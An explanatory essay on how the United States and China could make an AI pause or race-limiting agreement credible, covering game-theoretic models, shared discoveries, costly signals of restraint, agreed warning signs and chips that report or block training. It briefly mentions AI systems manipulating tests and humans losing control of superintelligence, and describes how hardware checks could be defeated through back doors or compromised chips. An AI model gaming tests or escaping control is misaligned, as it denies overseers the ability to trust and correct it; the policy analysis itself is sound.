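Retaliation deters cheating only if it can still hurt the cheater when it comes. Let *w* be the chance that a year of cheating produces a permanent lead, after which the cheater gets 5 points every year whatever its rival does. The cheater's average yearly payoff after the first year is then 1 + 4*w* instead of 1. If *w* is 25%, this payoff is 2, and δ has to be at least two thirds. If *w* is 50%, the payoff is 3, the same as for keeping the cap. The required δ is then 1, so even a very patient government would cheat.

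*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how a pause could slowly create this problem. In its illustrative case, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The follower gets about 81% of its early progress by copying the leader, and has less to copy as it gets closer. If both countries pause but keep installing chips, a secret training programme can use more computing power each month. By month 24 of the pause, the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

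The leader therefore has less and less time to respond, and needs more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worth the monitoring it requires once the leader has less than 6.89 months to respond, which happens in month 18.9. Halving the price of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a 60-month pause in its Plan A.

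These dates depend on assumed payoffs and on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months, so they are not forecasts. But they suggest that a pause on training should also limit new chips. They also count against the idea that equal rivals find it easier to restrain each other. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

### Sharing discoveries with the state that is behind

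The state leading in AI might persuade its rival not to race by sharing some of what it knows. *The IAEA Solution*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyses a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology while the leader shares other discoveries. The nuclear field has a similar bargain, in which states that renounce the bomb can get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

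Paying the laggard to stop its research would be less reliable than sharing discoveries with it. If the laggard stopped in return for a yearly sum, it would fall further behind, and the leader could eventually stop paying without much fear of a race. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal, and the leader cannot take them back. Neither side needs perfect monitoring for the pact to work.

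When technological dominance is very valuable, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. In a simplified example that leaves out the danger of the race itself, the winner of a race gets 100 points, while sharing discoveries takes 10 points from the leader and gives the laggard 30. The leader will keep sharing only if the laggard has at least a 10% chance of winning, since otherwise it loses less by letting the laggard race. A laggard with a smaller chance has no reason to hold back if it foresees that the leader will stop sharing. If the laggard's chance is above 30%, it expects more from racing than from the discoveries, and the leader may be unable to offer more without giving up its lead.

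Nobody knows whether the United States and China are within such a range, and sharing could push them out of it. If American discoveries raised China's chance of winning from 25% to 35%, China would do better to race. AI research is also hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts, because a better way to train a medical model may also help train a banned one. Trump's view that a leading country does not "open it up" suggests Washington would resist even a favourable deal.

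Methods for keeping AI under control might be easier to share. Ding (2024) points out in *Keep your enemies safer* that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. In Gan's example, verified safety research by both countries makes the pause last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less attractive.

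Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, go much further and propose that the United States and China together back the best AI laboratory in the world. A version of their argument published by LawAI, a research organisation, explains that a promise to exchange models would not be enough, because either country could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. If the joint laboratory stayed ahead of every other, access to its models would reassure both countries. But either government could overtake it by combining the shared models with secret research of its own, so the two would still need some way to detect this.

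### Restraint by the state in the lead

A country that is behind in AI has less reason to race, or to attack the leader's data centres, if it expects to survive losing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their existence. The concern is that AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way across every form of power. Patell and Guest are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared it might still start a war to prevent it.

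It is hard to make this promise believable because the United States would have to keep it after becoming much more powerful. Sanctions or losses that seem large today might then seem trivial. American intentions could also change, through a new president or because power tempted the old one. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal:

- Tying hands makes it costly to break the promise later, for example by pledging restraint in public. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country may no longer care what foreigners think.
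- Sunk costs are losses that the United States accepts now. An aggressive government would accept them too, because it would gain even more by avoiding a war until it was dominant.
- Instalment costs fall due later whatever the government does, so an aggressive government would also pay them.
- Reducible costs are losses that the United States accepts now but can recover by keeping its word. It could put assets in escrow, for instance, and forfeit them if it broke the promise.

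Escrow is the most promising of these in principle, because it gives the United States a material reason to keep its word. But the assets would have to be worth more to the United States than dominance. Someone would also have to hold them where a dominant United States could not seize them, and decide whether it had broken its promise. That holder would be a kind of guarantor, with much the same credibility problem.

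The alternative is to make aggression technically impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI systems that could not help attack other countries, or that always refused to. But developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and a rival would have to rule out that the United States had secret, unrestricted systems. The restricted systems might also invent something that people could use as a weapon, or help build an unrestricted successor.

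Partial reassurance may be enough if the rival is uncertain. For example, China might see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's government, for a combined risk of 10%. If American promises halve the 40% figure, the combined risk falls to 5%, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. But if China becomes certain that the advantage is possible and that the United States will get it, the same promises lower the risk only from 40% to 20%. Restraint therefore works best early, before a decisive lead looks likely.

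### Small steps and agreed warning signs

States can also reduce the temptation to cheat by dividing a large concession into small ones. If a state expects to gain 6 more points from an agreement but could gain 10 by cheating on one large concession, it will cheat. Splitting that concession into five successive ones, each offering 2 points for cheating, is safer as long as the rest of the agreement stays worth more than 2. Small steps still fail if together they leave one side unable to respond, which is Walter's objection to gradual disarmament in civil wars. Each state would therefore have to keep enough idle capacity to resume training.

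*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on when to slow or stop some AI development. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, does not think they can agree on a permanent limit on the speed of development or on what values AI should serve. She thinks they can agree that neither wants to lose control of AI or make catastrophic biological and cyber attacks easier. They would choose early warning signs, such as a sharp rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual increase in the use of chips. If dangerous abilities seemed to be approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the countries would slow or stop specified development work.

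An automatic brake would let the two governments agree on a response while neither knew who would be ahead, instead of negotiating it in a crisis. But someone would still have to report the warning sign that triggers the brake. Outsiders might notice a large purchase of chips, but only a company's own staff may know how much of its research is done by AI. Either government could delay the brake by keeping such evidence secret.

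Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* using a model of two rival AI companies. They think the model may also apply to the United States and China. Restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide its newest abilities until it releases an AI model, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The warning signs should therefore cover AI models that companies use only internally.

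An agreement meant to slow AI development must also restrict something that affects its pace. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies an economic model to the accord and concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory can still choose how much of its computing power to use for research. In that model, three racing laboratories complete the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule.

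Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance makes sense. The brake itself does not create those consequences. If China ignored a warning sign, the United States could end its own pause, but that would deter China only if the United States could still catch up.

### Chips that report and chips that block

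A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into AI chips that reports or restricts how they are used. Governments must still decide how to respond to a report, but if the chip blocks the computation, nobody has to decide whether to punish a state that has just broken the rules.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposed design that could both check compliance with an agreement and block violations. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, describe a secure processor that monitors what enters and leaves an AI chip. It could keep the chip out of a training run above an agreed size, or stop training until the model had passed certain tests. It would check compliance locally, so it would not have to send private data to a foreign inspector. If someone tampered with the casing, the chip would disable itself. Ammann,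 who helped develop the proposal, and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that blocking is necessary because a penalty after a catastrophe might come too late.

Governments would have to write the rules, and engineers would have to turn them into something a chip can measure, such as a limit on computation. The rules would need updates as training methods improved, and Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest that a quorum of authorised parties should approve each update. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider requiring consensus or a supermajority among the approvers, making each update expire, and keeping a basic set of rules to fall back on.

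The fallback matters as much as the voting rule. If chips stop working when an update expires, any state that can block a new one can threaten to shut down every other country's AI. If the chips keep running under the old rules, a state that benefits from an outdated cap can block its replacement. A fallback that allows ordinary uses but no new frontier training would be a reasonable compromise, provided the chip can distinguish the two.

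Both sides must also trust the manufacturer. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. China would have reason to fear something similar in an American security processor. An open design would let both sides examine the plans, but a factory could still add a hidden flaw. The two sides could design the chip together, or each could make its own security processor and have the chip shut down unless the two processors' outputs matched. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the security overhead from 5% to 10%. Both sides would still need to trust the casing around the two processors, which could perhaps have several layers made by different sides.

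They also want international staff and cameras in the factories, and close testing of about one in a thousand finished devices. If 1,000 devices are compromised, the testers have a 63% chance of picking at least one. The table compares this chance with how long the compromised chips would take to exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, using the earlier assumption about the speed of an H100.

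| Compromised chips | Chance that testers pick at least one | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 month |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 3 days |

This sampling protects only if the testers recognise the flaw, and it protects better against a large cluster than a small one. Stealing a finished model might take just one compromised device.

Existing chips have no such processor. Aarne and Petrie propose registering the powerful ones and searching for secret stockpiles, but would probably exempt consumer graphics chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world already has about 20 million frontier AI chips. If a fifth of the remaining stock wore out each year, as in an earlier example, more than 6 million would still work after five years, and a violator might need only a few thousand. The new chips are not ready, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate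 that the technology could take "several years" to develop.

### Whether hardware can replace a guarantor

A chip that blocks banned training reduces what a violator can expect to gain, so a less credible threat from the guarantor can still deter cheating. In the earlier example, cheating was worth 10 points, the chance of timely exposure was 80% and the penalty was 40 points, so the guarantor had to act at least 31% of the time. If chips blocked 80% of attempts, cheating would be worth only 2 points on average, and the guarantor would have to act about 6% of the time. If successful cheating were worth 100 points, that penalty alone would not deter it even if the guarantor always acted, but with the chips it would be enough if the guarantor acted about 63% of the time.

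The parties have largely just moved their trust from a guarantor to the people who make the chips and hold the keys. A manufacturer could install a back door, the holders of the update keys could conspire, and a government could seize a data centre and take its time trying to break into the chips. Aarne and Petrie assume that the prospect of some form of retaliation after detection would deter attacks on the system, so somebody must still be willing to retaliate.

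But trust in hardware has advantages over trust in a guarantor. Rivals can examine a chip before they rely on it, which they can't do with a future president's decisions. They can also divide the keys so that neither can loosen the rules alone. A guarantor can break its promise by doing nothing, but a manufacturer that secretly helped one side would have to get past the other side's designers, testers and factory staff.

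Hardware could also help with open withdrawal, which inspectors cannot prevent. If chips needed a new licence every few months, a state that left the agreement could lose the use of them. This would penalise withdrawal immediately, without sanctions or bombing. Licensing would also give foreigners power over chips that hospitals, banks and armies might depend on, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one side could exploit flaws in the licensing system to restrict the other's chips. A government worried about this would keep a reserve of unrestricted chips or build its own. FlexHEGs would then delay a determined state and make its preparations easier to notice, but would not stop it permanently.

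### What governments have to believe

How much these designs must achieve depends on what governments think they would gain and risk by racing. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this with a few numbers. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that develops carefully while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below 50%, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of *c* from the added danger.

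A country that accelerates while the other is careful gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If both governments put *c* at 10, each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If they put it at 40, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is.

Even then, neither country will hold back if its rival is accelerating, because doing so would not avoid the danger and would reduce its own chance of being first. The less worried country can therefore decide the outcome. If China puts *c* at 40 and the United States puts it at 10, the United States accelerates and China follows. This assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it added more than 24 points of expected loss for each country, China would do better to hold back even if the United States accelerated.

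Under the RAND numbers, a better deal for the loser also helps because it reduces the gain from accelerating. If shared benefits and believable restraint raised *B* from 20 to 80, that gain would fall to 6, and a danger of 10 would be enough to make mutual care stable.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI and the game ends. Cooperation is easier if AGI seems distant, because the countries expect many rounds of benefits from cooperating. Suppose *A*, *B* and *x* keep their original values, *c* is 10, and each round without AGI still gives a country 3 points for mutual restraint, 1 for a race and 5 for accelerating alone. The threat of permanent retaliation can then sustain restraint if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but not if the chance is 50%. An agreement that works while AGI seems far away could therefore collapse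 when both sides think it is close.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing to superintelligence also show why a race is dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. If both hold, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The owner might also lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to end democracy at home.

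Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. Verification could then be far from perfect, and they think outside enforcement would probably be unnecessary.

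The conclusion depends heavily on the 2 points for racing alone. A government that thinks it could control superintelligence and avoid a war might put the value at 9, and would then need to be 50% sure that its rival would hold back. Above 10 points, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman also describe a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds superintelligence, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would do the same.

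A leader may also see the payoffs differently from the country. Superintelligence could concentrate power in a few hands, and a leader who expected to hold that power might find racing more attractive. Katzke and Futerman's model does not include this incentive because they treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, enough danger can rule out a permanent race. The risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, so a leader can reduce it by stopping. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are possible when it is moderate, and only restraint is possible when it is high. Faster safety research also favours restraint, but it cannot rule out a race by itself.

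Better information about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which also uses a formal model, finds that two states may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may cut safety to win if they learn they are close. Inspectors who verify an AI cap should therefore report whether each country has complied, without revealing exactly how close the two are.
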